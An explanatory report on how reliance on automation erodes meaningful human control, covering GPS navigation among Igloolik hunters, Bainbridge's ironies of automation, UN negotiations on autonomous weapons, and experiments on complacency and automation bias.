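# Automation dependence and meaningful human control of autonomous systems

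## Automation, reliance and dependence

Automation is the use of a machine to do all or part of a task that a person did or could do. An autonomous system, once started, chooses and carries out actions without a person directing each one. Laws and professional rules usually keep a human formally in charge of such machines, as pilot, commander, doctor or supervisor. Human control is meaningful, rather than nominal, when that person can understand, judge and change what the system does, and can answer for it. Engineering psychologists have long asked whether people keep such control once they depend on the machine, and the question has more recently arisen in the law of weapons and the regulation of AI.

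The Inuit hunters of Igloolik, an island in the Canadian Arctic, were some of the world's most skilled navigators when satellite navigation (GPS) reached them. About 40 of them owned receivers when the anthropologist Claudio Aporta first went there in the 1990s. According to O'Connor's *GPS gives directions, but what does it take away?*, GPS helped most in the walrus hunt, where a boat could head straight home with the shore out of sight and burn less fuel. The magazine Mother Jones reported that sea fog there can be so thick that a crew without GPS must drop anchor. Hunters who had grown up on the land used GPS little, or as a supplement to what they read from wind, snow and landmarks. Those who made it their main guide were mostly younger.

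Aporta (2005), in *From map to horizon; from trail to journey*, describes young people, lost or stuck, who could not tell more experienced Inuit over the radio where they were, because they did not know the place names, wind directions and trails that older people use to describe a position. GPS receivers can break, and in that climate they can freeze. GPS is only part of the cause. Aporta also points to the end of an older way of learning, out on the land and often at the pace of a dog sled, which schools had not replaced. Some of the younger hunters had therefore never learned the older way of navigating, but the receiver and the snowmobile let them travel far without it. A teacher at Nunavut Arctic College told O'Connor that anybody could now get a hundred miles out "almost without thinking".

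### What a machine takes over

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) distinguishes four functions that a machine can take over from a person: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying the action out. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (Vu, Haase and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of each. A dashboard of live sales figures gathers and presents information, pattern-finding software analyses large volumes of data, an expert system recommends a decision, and an assembly-line robot does physical work. A self-driving car combines all four functions. The 2000 model also has a ten-level scale from no automation to full automation, so a designer can decide both what to automate and how far.

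The division matters because a person can still make the final choice while the machine does much of the work that leads to it. Someone who picks from three routes on a screen makes a decision, but the machine has already drawn the map, estimated the times and left out a fourth route. Parasuraman and colleagues argue more generally that automation changes human activity rather than merely replacing it.

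Engineers and officials have a different vocabulary for the person's place in the process. They speak of "the loop", meaning roughly the cycle of decisions that runs it. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, finds the phrase in a 1965 review for NASA, which divided control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. A third position, "on" the loop, joined them later. The usual definitions for weapons come from Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012):

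- With a human *in* the loop, the weapon can select targets and deliver force only on a human command.
- With a human *on* the loop, it can do both by itself while an operator watches and can override it.
- With the human *out of* the loop, it does both without any human input or interaction.

From the start, Human Rights Watch counted a weapon in the middle category as fully autonomous if the operator's supervision was so limited that the human was effectively out of the loop.

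DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, wants the Pentagon to stop using the terms "in the loop" and "on the loop". His best example is adaptive cruise control, which maintains a car's speed and its distance from the vehicle in front once the driver sets it. The driver is in the loop if the loop covers all of driving, including steering and deciding whether to switch the system on or off, but on the loop if it covers only controlling speed and distance. DiNapoli adds that the terms set no threshold for the quality of human involvement. A person who approves every strike without reading the screen is in the loop by definition. The terms still have some use because they show who must act before the machine does, but they don't show whether that person could have acted otherwise.

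### Reliance and two kinds of dependence

Reliance means using a tool's output or letting it act, whether or not one could manage without it. Operator dependence means that a person can no longer do or check a task adequately without the tool. Supplier dependence means that a person can do a task only while someone else provides the tool, and only on the provider's terms.

Not all writers on the subject use the words this way. *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 119 software practitioners about large language models, the programs behind AI chatbots. It uses "dependence" to mean that a tool has become part of someone's daily routine because it is useful, which is closer to reliance here, and does not treat this as a problem in itself. Many respondents turned to the model before documentation or colleagues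 but still checked its output. Overreliance is also different from dependence as the term is used here, since a person can rely too much on a system and still be able to do the job alone. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called overreliance "misuse" and linked it to failures of monitoring and to biased decisions. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), an analysis of real conversations with AI models, defines dependency much as this report does. Heavy use, even across many areas of life, does not count as dependency if the user still functions independently and has other resources.

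A hand drill is a simple example of reliance without dependence. A joiner may rely on one every day, but it takes over only part of the action. There is no operator dependence, because the joiner could bore the hole more slowly with a gimlet and can see at any time whether it is straight. There is also no supplier dependence, because the maker cannot alter a drill after selling it and another maker's drill would work as well.

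A driver who knows the city may use a navigation app on every trip to check traffic without depending on it, because they could stop using it tomorrow. A driver who has only ever followed the app's directions does depend on it. They cannot find the way without it and, more importantly for control, cannot tell when it proposes a bad route. O'Connor retells the story of Alianakuluk, an Igloolik elder who had the knowledge to judge a route for himself. Searchers on a rescue wanted to follow a GPS course that he judged would run into rough pressure ridges and perhaps to the edge of the ice. He led them another way, navigating by the snowbanks that the prevailing wind had built. Nobody tried the GPS course, so the comparison rests on his word. Navigation apps also involve intermediaries, meaning companies, network operators or states that stand between a user and a tool and can change, restrict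 or withdraw it. Losing the app would be a nuisance for the driver who knows the city. The other driver can make the trip only by accepting the intermediaries' terms, using a rival app, or having a paper map and being able to read it.

The two kinds of dependence can occur separately, as when a hospital uses a decision aid that runs on a vendor's servers. Suppose the aid reads scans and suggests diagnoses. It is then a decision-support system, meaning software that recommends an action and leaves the decision formally to a person. A radiologist who trained before the aid arrived can check any single suggestion. But if the hospital has set a daily list that is too long to finish without the aid, the department depends on the vendor to keep the service running, and must accept the vendor's price and current version. This is supplier dependence, even though the radiologist can still read scans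 unaided. Moving the software onto the hospital's own machines would remove much of it, but would not help a junior doctor who has never read a scan unaided. A doctor with both kinds of dependence is worst placed, because the vendor can change the software overnight and the doctor has no independent way to notice.

The direct test of operator dependence is to switch the tool off and measure how well the person does the task without it. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran this test with fraction problems. They gave one randomly chosen group an AI chatbot for twelve problems, then removed it without warning for three more. That group solved 57% of the last three, against 74% for people who had worked alone throughout. The comparison was flawed because the rule for excluding weak participants could miss those who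 had got their answers from the chatbot. When the researchers screened everyone with a pretest instead, the gap was smaller, at 71% against 77%.

*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) found no reliable difference between board-game players who had an AI helper and those who did not. Players with the helper ended with about 27 of 64 discs, against 22 for the others, and the two groups did about equally well once the helper was removed. The loss that Liu and colleagues measured after a session of about 15 minutes falls well short of operator dependence, since most participants could still solve the problems, but it suggests that the decline can begin quickly.

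### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the classic account of how reliance could turn into operator dependence, draws on process industries such as chemical manufacturing. It describes a designer who thinks human operators are unreliable and tries to eliminate them. The designer automates as much as possible and leaves the operator an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody could work out how to automate. Parasuraman and Riley later called this kind of design "abuse" of automation, because it makes the operator's role a by-product of the machine.

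Operators of an automatic system typically have two remaining duties, to watch it and to take over when it fails. An experienced operator who changes a plant's output makes few adjustments and brings it smoothly to the new level, while a novice overshoots and the output swings around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so a veteran who has spent years monitoring may handle the controls like a novice. Knowledge fades too, because people recall quickly only what they use often. An operator who steps in suddenly also knows little about what the plant has just been doing. Bainbridge observed that manual operators might come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for it. Operators usually have to take over when something has already gone wrong, which is when the job needs more skill than average.

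Monitoring an automated system is also difficult. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. Alarms can detect problems, but then someone has to notice when an alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not ensure that they pay attention, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

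Even a perfectly alert operator can face what Bainbridge calls an "impossible task" when monitoring a computer's decisions. If the computer makes the decisions because it can weigh more factors than a person, and weigh them faster, the person cannot check in real time that it is following its rules correctly, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. But if the designers brought in the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear why human judgement should prevail when the two disagree.

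Her final irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need human help, may require the most spending on operator training, because the work itself no longer gives operators any practice. At one plant she knew of, operators switched the process to manual on the night shift unless managers were present, which seems to have been their own remedy for the lack of practice.

*Ironies of Automation* is a five-page argument based on other people's studies, and it does not measure how fast operators decline. Some of the studies it cites suggest that automation can help operators instead. In a cockpit simulator, overall control was better with an autopilot than without. In another study, pilots dealing with an emergency in the aircraft reported more planning when using the autopilot, apparently because it freed them to think about other things.

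### The argument from dependence to lost control

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, carry Bainbridge's reasoning over to AI agents, which are programs that work through many steps on a user's behalf. An agent asks for approval again and again, its user stops paying close attention to the requests, and meanwhile the user gets less practice at the work under review. In their phrase, "oversight degrades the overseer". Theirs is a position paper, and it draws on research into older automation as well as early studies of agents. It is mainly about the overseer's own capacities. With the supplier added, the argument has four steps:

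1. Control is meaningful only if a person can understand, judge and change what a system does in time.
2. Regular reliance weakens the attention, awareness and skill that this takes.
3. Regular reliance also leaves the person needing a tool that others can change or withdraw.
4. So the formal human role can remain while control shrinks.

Weakened ability and a supplier's power can each, on their own, reduce a person's control while their job title stays the same. A radiologist with every skill intact could lose control to the vendor, and an operator who owns the machine outright could lose it through lack of practice. The argument does not establish how often this happens or how far it goes. It also does not depend on the machine doing the task worse than the person did. Where the machine does it better, people may have good reason to accept some loss of control, but they would still need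 to know that they had lost it.

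## What makes human control meaningful

The first step of the argument is that meaningful control depends on a capable person, but it matters when that person must be capable. If control requires a skilled and attentive operator at the moment the machine acts, anything that dulls the operator's skill or attention directly reduces control. The operator's decline matters less if engineers and commanders can secure control beforehand, by testing the machine and limiting where and when it operates. Most thinking on this question comes from a dispute over weapons that choose their own targets.

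### From a campaign paper to Geneva

In March 2013 a British defence minister assured Parliament that the operation of weapon systems would "always be under human control". That wording could cover a person who switches a machine on and walks away. Article 36, a British campaign group, responded the next month in a paper on UK policy, calling for *meaningful* human control over individual attacks. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, credit that paper with the first use of the phrase. By May 2014 it was a major theme at the first UN discussions of autonomous weapons, in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that bans or restricts particular kinds of arms.

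Article 36 explained more fully in 2016 what it meant by meaningful human control. It wanted predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user, timely human judgement with a chance to intervene, and accountability. Engineers have to work on the first of these long before an attack. Timely judgement also requires a person who is capable of exercising it when the attack takes place.

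The Pentagon's own standard, Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise judgment by deciding when and where to launch a weapon, without steering or supervising it afterwards. The word "appropriate" lets the level vary, which the United States defended in a 2018 working paper for the UN talks, arguing that no single level suits every context.

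The directive also requires a weapon to finish its engagements within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, or else stop or ask the operator for further input. Trained operators must be able to read its interface and have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Senior officials must review most new kinds of autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding. These duties fall mainly on people who act well before anyone fires. The directive does not forbid a weapon that selects and strikes a target with nobody watching. Article 36, by contrast, called for human control over each individual attack, so the two sides differ mostly over which decision a person has to make.

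### What states have agreed, and what they have not

In 2023 the CCW's members told a Group of Governmental Experts to draft, by consensus, elements of a possible instrument on autonomous weapons. Its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, revised a "rolling text" from session to session. According to Varella's *Make It or Break It* (2025), the working phrase became "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and delegations were still debating its meaning in September 2025.

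The requirement became softer along the way. A version from November 2024 included a ban on using autonomous weapons that operate without such control, as Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records. By December 2025 the ban had gone. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) stated instead that human judgement and control "is needed" for compliance with the law, and that states "should" ensure it through measures such as these:

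- a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations;
- limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, so that those responsible can anticipate the effects;
- no significant change to the mission's parameters by the system itself, including through learning during the mission;
- timely deactivation, or a mechanism by which the weapon destroys or disables itself;
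- a defined perimeter, and military objects as the only targets.

None of the draft's five provisions requires a person to watch or approve a particular strike. A self-destruct timer would satisfy the fourth with no operator present. The draft also called for training, understandable interfaces and steps against automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid's wrong advice or miss problems it fails to flag, but it set no standard for how well an operator must perform.

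The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after several late changes. The report's phrase was now "control and human judgment". In *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Human Rights Watch had urged states three days earlier to attach "human" to both nouns. According to a United Nations transcript, Greece also preferred the older wording but accepted the new one because the text made clear that humans exercise the control.

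Another change matters more for dependence. The December draft asked states to ensure that a weapon's capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects "are understood". On 3 September the chair told delegates that the revised draft asked only that they *can* be understood, because understanding is difficult to ensure (automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). A weapon can therefore meet the revised requirement even if the person in charge of it understands very little about it.

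Governments also read the agreed words differently. Just before adoption, Türkiye said that "control and human judgment" created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use, according to another United Nations transcript. The following week, Russia called human control important but wanted each state to choose its "specific forms and methods", according to the transcript of a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. At the same meeting, Austria regretted that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute.

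Before the review conference in November, more than 70 states were ready to negotiate from the group's text (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). But the CCW decides by consensus among its 128 parties, and opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, blocked a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty (Jurist, *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons*, 2026). The experts instead have 2027 and 2028 to draw up an instrument, and states will decide only afterwards whether it will be legally binding. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called this a significant step forward. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate" and renewed its call for binding rules (ICRC, 2026). No treaty yet defines how much control a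 human must have, and the more detailed accounts come from scholars.

### An informed decision

Horowitz and Scharre, then both at a Washington think tank, looked at what advocates of the phrase had said and at how soldiers use existing weapons. They arrived at three components:

1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
2. They have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they do is lawful.
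3. Engineers have designed and tested the weapon, and the military has trained its operators, so that control is effective.

Horowitz and Scharre use the test case of a fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft too far away to see. The pilot may have only seconds to decide and relies entirely on sensors and processors for information, and a computer then guides the missile. Horowitz and Scharre count this as meaningful control and argue that any usable definition must include it. Dependence on machines for information therefore cannot rule out control by itself, because that would mean nobody has had control in air combat for decades.

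The design, testing and training in the third component all happen before use, but the effects of training have to last, and Bainbridge's point that skills fade without practice applies here. The first two components need a capable person when someone commits the weapon, which may be well before it strikes. A commander who sends a weapon into a stretch of open sea for an hour, knowing what ships are there, could satisfy all three components without watching what follows.

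### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers of technology Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven shifted the focus further from the operator. They adapted John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which holds that people control their conduct when it comes from a process that responds to reasons and that they have made their own. They applied this theory to a whole system of people and machines, and set two conditions for meaningful human control.

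*Tracking* means that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. If a commander wants to spare the wounded and a weapon breaks off its attack when an ambulance enters the area, the weapon has tracked the commander's reason, even if the commander was not watching. A manually fired weapon could track that reason less well if the gunner's display did not show the ambulance.

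*Tracing* means that at least one person in the chain of design and use understands what the system can do and what effects it may have, and also understands that others may justly hold them responsible for it. This person can be a designer or a commander rather than the operator.

Both conditions can hold without a capable person at the moment of use, so this account gives the least support to the argument from dependence. A car or a weapon could be under meaningful human control even if its nominal operator is incapable. Each condition is still hard to meet. Designers have to anticipate the situations in which human reasons will matter, and the word "relevant" doesn't settle whose reasons count when the manufacturer, the commander and the law conflict. Tracing fails if the designer never foresaw the setting and the user never understood the machine. It could also stop holding when a supplier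 replaces the software that the responsible person had studied.

Networks of weapons and sensors add a further difficulty. The UN report characterises an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together". In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari points out that the components of a network that identify, validate and strike a target may all change with circumstances. It is then not always possible to know in advance what counts as the weapon, and when that is unknown, it is hard to name the person who understands the weapon.

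### Reasons for wanting a human

*Autonomous Weapons Systems and Meaningful Human Control* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2020) starts from the purpose of human involvement and gives the human three roles, each with different timing requirements.

As a *fail-safe*, the human prevents a malfunction from turning into an attack on civilians. This requires someone who can notice that something is wrong at the moment of use and stop it. Perimeters and self-destruct mechanisms can partly replace that person, but only for failures the designers anticipated, and a human fail-safe is valuable largely for catching unforeseen failures.

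As the *bearer of accountability*, the human is someone a court or a superior can fairly hold accountable for a wrongful strike. A person who knowingly made a bad decision the day before the strike can fill that role.

As a *moral agent*, the human makes sure that a machine does not make the decision to kill. People can disagree about whether a decision made in advance is enough. Someone who authorises strikes on any tank in a valley has made a moral choice about a class of targets, but not about the crew of a particular tank. People who believe that every victim is owed individual consideration will want the decision made closer to the time of the strike.

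The two authors would require a high degree of control by default and permit less only where states have agreed on exceptions, depending on the task, the environment and the machine's abilities. They borrow their scale from the roboticist Noel Sharkey, who distinguished five levels:

1. A human deliberates about a target before starting any attack.
2. Software offers a list of targets, and a human chooses which to attack.
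3. Software selects a target, and a human must approve it before the attack.
4. Software selects a target, and a human has a limited time to veto the attack.
5. Software selects a target and attacks with no human involvement.

Sharkey's ideal at the first level requires the human to be fully aware of the situation in the target area at the time of the attack, notice changes since the attack was planned, take an active part in the decision, have time to think about the target and the likely harm, and be able to call the attack off quickly. He accepts the second level if the human meets the same standard. He rejects the third, although a human still makes the final decision, because a person who receives one recommendation tends to look for reasons to accept it. Experiments on automation bias can test how strong that tendency is in practice.

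Sharkey's view implies that the first step of the argument is plainly true and that operator dependence destroys control as soon as it begins. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's view allows that dependence may not affect control at all. Particular cases make the disagreement easier to judge.

### A light and a ten-second veto

In a 2016 paper for Article 36, Roff and Moyes concluded that pressing a button on a computer's cue, without awareness, is not human control in any substantive sense. They used a case much like that of a person who presses a "fire" button whenever a light comes on, without knowing what the light means or where the missile goes. This does not meet Horowitz and Scharre's first two components or Sharkey's standard. The person is also not a fail-safe, since they would press the button just as readily if the light were faulty.

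If the light comes on only when the commander's reasons favour an attack, and the commander understands the arrangement and accepts responsibility for it, then by the criteria of tracking and tracing the system may well be under the commander's meaningful control. The presser contributes nothing, and a wire could replace them. This answer seems right, and it is useful in practice because asking *whose* control a system is under prevents a government or company from citing the presser as evidence of oversight.

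A trained person who has ten seconds at a screen to veto a strike that will otherwise go ahead is at Sharkey's fourth level of control, which he rejects. Yet Horowitz and Scharre accept the fighter pilot, who also has only seconds to decide. One difference is that the strike goes ahead if the person with the veto is distracted, whereas a distracted pilot does not fire. Another is that the pilot already knows the situation from a briefing and from following the engagement. An air-defence operator who has watched the same patch of sky for an hour may need only three seconds to see that an approaching object is an airliner, but ten minutes would not be enough for an operator who has to find out from nothing who is inside a building.

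A short window for an operator to veto a system's action can have some value, but that value depends almost entirely on the operator's awareness and skill, which reliance on the machine is thought to weaken. A design that leaves the human only this veto is therefore more exposed to operator dependence than a weapon with tight limits and no veto.

Limits set in advance can fail if a target's status later changes. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus carrying soldiers, which can make it a lawful target. If the bus goes back to carrying only civilians before an autonomous weapon sent against it strikes, the weapon hits a protected object. A tank or a military radar is much less likely to change status in this way. The ICRC therefore wants states to limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature,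 and to ban those that target people, who may surrender or be wounded after launch. It also considers testing and predictability essential to meaningful human control.

The bus example suggests that a judgement made beforehand can stand in for a capable person at the moment of use as long as the facts behind it are likely to hold until the machine acts. If those facts may change, someone has to check them again. The first step of the argument is sound if it requires only that someone competent make the judgement, late enough that it still holds at that point. Requiring a competent operator to stand by for every action would be too strong. Planners and commanders can also come to depend on software, so moving control to an earlier stage protects it only if the people at that stage can still check what they approve.

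### Blame without control

When the human role is only formal, the operator can be blamed for something they had little control over. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the operator to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology.

One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A control room light showed the signal sent to the valve, not the valve's position, so the operators believed it had closed, and they cut back the emergency cooling. Early accounts blamed human error. A presidential commission agreed that the operators had made mistakes but also found serious faults in their training, the control room's design, and the conduct of the companies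 and the regulator.

Much of the case for human control of weapons rests on the worry that nobody will be held responsible when they fail. Horowitz and Scharre describe an "accountability gap", in which a weapon malfunctions and strikes the wrong target, and no human answers for it because no human chose that target. A rule that names a responsible person closes the gap, but it may make that person a crumple zone, blamed for a failure they had little power to prevent. Under the draft UN text, responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines". This is right, but a state could comply by assigning responsibility to a lieutenant who has ten seconds to veto a strike. Being answerable is part of meaningful control only when the person also had the knowledge, time and authority to act differently. An operator who has lost the skill to check the machine because of a work routine someone else designed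 could easily become a crumple zone.

### Two objections

Critics of the phrase "meaningful human control", and some of its supporters, find it too vague to guide anyone. Horowitz and Scharre warned that without a definition it would only shift the debate to what "meaningful" means, or become a platitude that falsely suggests something has been settled. Defenders reply that law often works with open terms. Soldiers already have to judge, without a formula, whether expected civilian harm is "excessive". Rebecca Crootof, a law professor, argued in 2016 that the phrase's imprecision had helped it win wide support, and that existing humanitarian law could supply a minimum content. The UN drafts also show that negotiators can turn the phrase into fairly concrete limits on time, area and targets.

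The objection still partly applies to the requirements for operators, which the drafts describe in less detail than those for machines. Drafters could fix this by stating what an operator must be able to detect, how quickly, and how well with the aid switched off. The EU's AI Act does at least require the people who oversee high-risk systems to have competence, training and authority.

The other objection is that results matter more than control. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued since the 2000s that machines might obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, because they feel no fear or anger and do not need to shoot first to protect themselves. Russia told the preparatory meeting in September 2026 that autonomous weapons could do less harm by the standards of humanitarian law. Horowitz and Scharre ask what problem human control would still solve if a weapon met every requirement of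 the law.

Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) argue for human control even assuming that machines follow the law better than people do. Horowitz and Scharre collect several grounds that others have offered for such a position. One concerns results, since a machine with a better average record than soldiers may still fail in a way no soldier could, by attacking a large number of wrong targets before anyone stops it. On this ground, human control is a safeguard, and good evidence about failures could show that it does more harm than it prevents. Another ground is that weighing civilian lives against military advantage is a moral judgement, which a person ought to make even if a machine would reach the same answer.

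The moral argument for human control would hold even if the machine made no errors. But if the machine really does kill fewer civilians by mistake, those who insist on a human decision are accepting extra deaths, and they owe some account of how many. The argument also doesn't support a merely formal human role, because a tired operator who lets the time for a veto run out has not given the victim of an attack whatever human deliberation the victim is owed.

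## Complacency and automation bias

The second step of the argument is that regular reliance weakens the attention, awareness and skill that control requires. Because attention can fade within minutes, psychologists can study it in a laboratory, and they have done so since the early 1990s under the names *automation complacency* and *automation bias*. Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its failures warrant, usually because attention goes to other tasks. The draft UN text on autonomous weapons called for steps against automation bias, and Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) warn in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that it can erode a user's ability to meaningfully control an AI system.

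Complacency is a failure to monitor an automated system closely enough, and it can go on for months without harm if the system doesn't fail. Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistaken decision. In an *error of omission*, the aid fails to report a problem and the person does nothing, although other instruments show it. In an *error of commission*, the aid gives wrong advice and the person follows it, although other information contradicts it. A control-room operator who has stopped checking the pressure gauge, and so misses a leak that the alarm also missed, has been complacent and has made an error of omission. A pilot who sees that a gauge contradicts the computer and follows the computer anyway is biased without being complacent. Usage of the terms varies. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015) links bias to wrong advice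 and complacency to missing advice, so its "complacency" covers what others call errors of omission.

Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, apply the term "automation bias" only to mistakes where the person could reasonably have found evidence that the aid was wrong. This excludes mistakes caused by bad luck, as when a pilot follows a wrong instruction that nothing on board contradicts, or by bad management, as when an analyst's workload leaves no time to check.

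Trust is an attitude toward a machine, while complacency and automation bias are things people do. Trust becomes overtrust only when it exceeds what the system's performance warrants. People can also defer to a machine they do not trust. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom doubted that software could reliably predict reoffending but preferred to use it anyway because doing so reduced the professional risk of their decisions.

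### Watching a machine while doing something else

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency affects performance. Forty people completed four half-hour sessions of a flight simulation on a personal computer. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The participants were supposed to catch any malfunctions the routine missed. For some participants, the routine's reliability (the share of malfunctions it detected) stayed either high or low throughout. For others, it switched between low and high every ten minutes.

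After about 20 minutes, people using automation with constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people using automation whose reliability changed every ten minutes. Some of the constant systems had low reliability throughout, so consistency seems to have mattered as well as the level of reliability. Changes in reliability give operators a reason to keep monitoring the automation.

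When monitoring was the only task, people caught the failures very efficiently, regardless of the pattern of reliability. Bainbridge had doubted that anyone could watch a quiet display effectively for much more than half an hour. These sessions were too short to prove her wrong, but they suggest that complacent operators, at least at first, can still pay attention and are directing it to other tasks. Employers often automate monitoring so that one person can also do other work, which then takes up the attention needed to catch the machine's failures.

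### The same events with and without an aid

A missed event is evidence against automation only if people would have noticed it without automation. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick addressed this problem in an experiment published in 1999, which Skitka describes in detail for NASA in *Automation*. Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep their aircraft on a moving target, and pressed buttons in response to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone or the aircraft passing a marker on the map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned this group that the aid could fail, and said that the gauges and map were always right. The aid failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions on six other occasions.

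On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while students without an aid missed 0.18 of the same six. The aided group also followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and only one person followed none.

Yet the aided group did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68. The averages imply that the aided group gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events the aid handled properly, and about six fewer on the 12 where it failed. The higher total score justifies recommending the aid for this task, but it doesn't show that users had become much worse at catching the events the aid missed.

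The students underestimated the aid, believing that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. Overtrust, in the simple sense of thinking the machine better than it is, therefore does not explain their errors. They knew the aid made mistakes, yet they often did not use the perfect source of information on the same screen. The two groups steered about equally well, so the students with the aid did not put the attention they saved into flying. Errors of both kinds were more common among students who felt that the aid let them offload responsibility for the gauges and the map.

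Trained pilots have made similar mistakes. In a 1992 study by Mosier and colleagues, which Jovchevski and colleagues recount, an automated checklist advised pilots in a simulator to shut down the wrong engine during a fire. Three quarters of them shut it down, compared with a quarter of those who used a traditional checklist.

### Not looking, or looking and not believing

People can follow a machine's wrong advice because they never checked it, or because they checked and trusted the machine anyway. Skitka tried to separate these explanations with a written scenario. Seventy students imagined flying a twin-engine aircraft whose computer reported a fire in the first engine, while the gauges showed that the second was failing. Each student made 18 choices, which varied the stated reliability of the computer and the gauges and whether an airport was nearby or far away. The students generally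 believed whichever source was more reliable, and showed no overall preference for the computer. Skitka inferred that people in the simulated flights had mostly failed to look at the gauges. The inference is reasonable, though the students had plenty of time and were shown the contradiction directly.

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) examined whether people check an automated aid's diagnoses. Participants supervised a simulated life-support system in a space capsule while an aid diagnosed its faults. They had to click to see the readings that could confirm or refute a diagnosis, so the researchers could tell what each person had checked. In two earlier studies with much the same task, 21% and 75% of participants accepted a wrong diagnosis. Most of them had not checked it properly, and people who had never seen the aid fail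 in training checked least.

But not every error came from a failure to check. Manzey and colleagues' results suggest that some people saw the contradicting readings and discounted them, while others opened the right readings but did not take in what they showed. The researchers compare the second case to "looking but not seeing", and a log of mouse clicks would record it as a check.

Jovchevski and colleagues call automation bias *weak* when someone follows an automated aid without looking at the evidence, and *strong* when they follow it after looking. They think the weak form can amount to negligence, but the strong form troubles them more, because a machine's disagreement is enough to make the person give up a judgement they have made or could make. Their clearest evidence is a 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues, in which players decided whether to cooperate with a stranger after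 seeing how the stranger had behaved before. Among players who thought the stranger very likely to refuse, 6% cooperated without advice, and 44% cooperated when they received advice to do so labelled as coming from an AI. Advice labelled as coming from a human expert had no significant effect.

An organisation's options depend on whether a person has stopped looking at the evidence or has seen it and trusts the machine over it. Someone who has stopped looking can still check, and may do so if the work allows. Better displays will do little for someone who has already seen the evidence and discounted it.

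### How attention drifts away

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and combined complacency and automation bias in one model centred on attention.

The model starts with the conditions of the work. These include characteristics of the person, such as their attitude to technology; of the situation, such as the number of tasks and the time available; and of the machine, including how reliable and consistent it is and whether it recommends an action or only presents information. Researchers disagree about how much this last condition matters. In a 2001 simulator study by Sarter and Schroeder, wrong information about ice on the aircraft harmed performance more when the aid also recommended a response. But in Manzey and colleagues' first experiment, complacency and bias appeared whether the aid only diagnosed the fault,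 also listed the repairs, or carried them out once the participant agreed.

Under these conditions, an operator with several tasks gives less attention to the one the machine seems to be handling. They may look at it less often, or look at it while thinking about something else.

While an automated system works, checking it less often does no harm and leaves the operator time for other tasks. Each uneventful shift makes slightly less checking seem reasonable. Noticing a failure has the opposite effect, and Manzey and colleagues found that failures changed behaviour more strongly than good experience did. But an operator who has stopped checking notices fewer failures, and so gets less of the experience that would correct the habit.

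Eventually the machine makes a mistake while nobody is watching closely, and the result is an error of omission or commission. Until then, a manager who judges by results cannot tell a complacent operator from a careful one.

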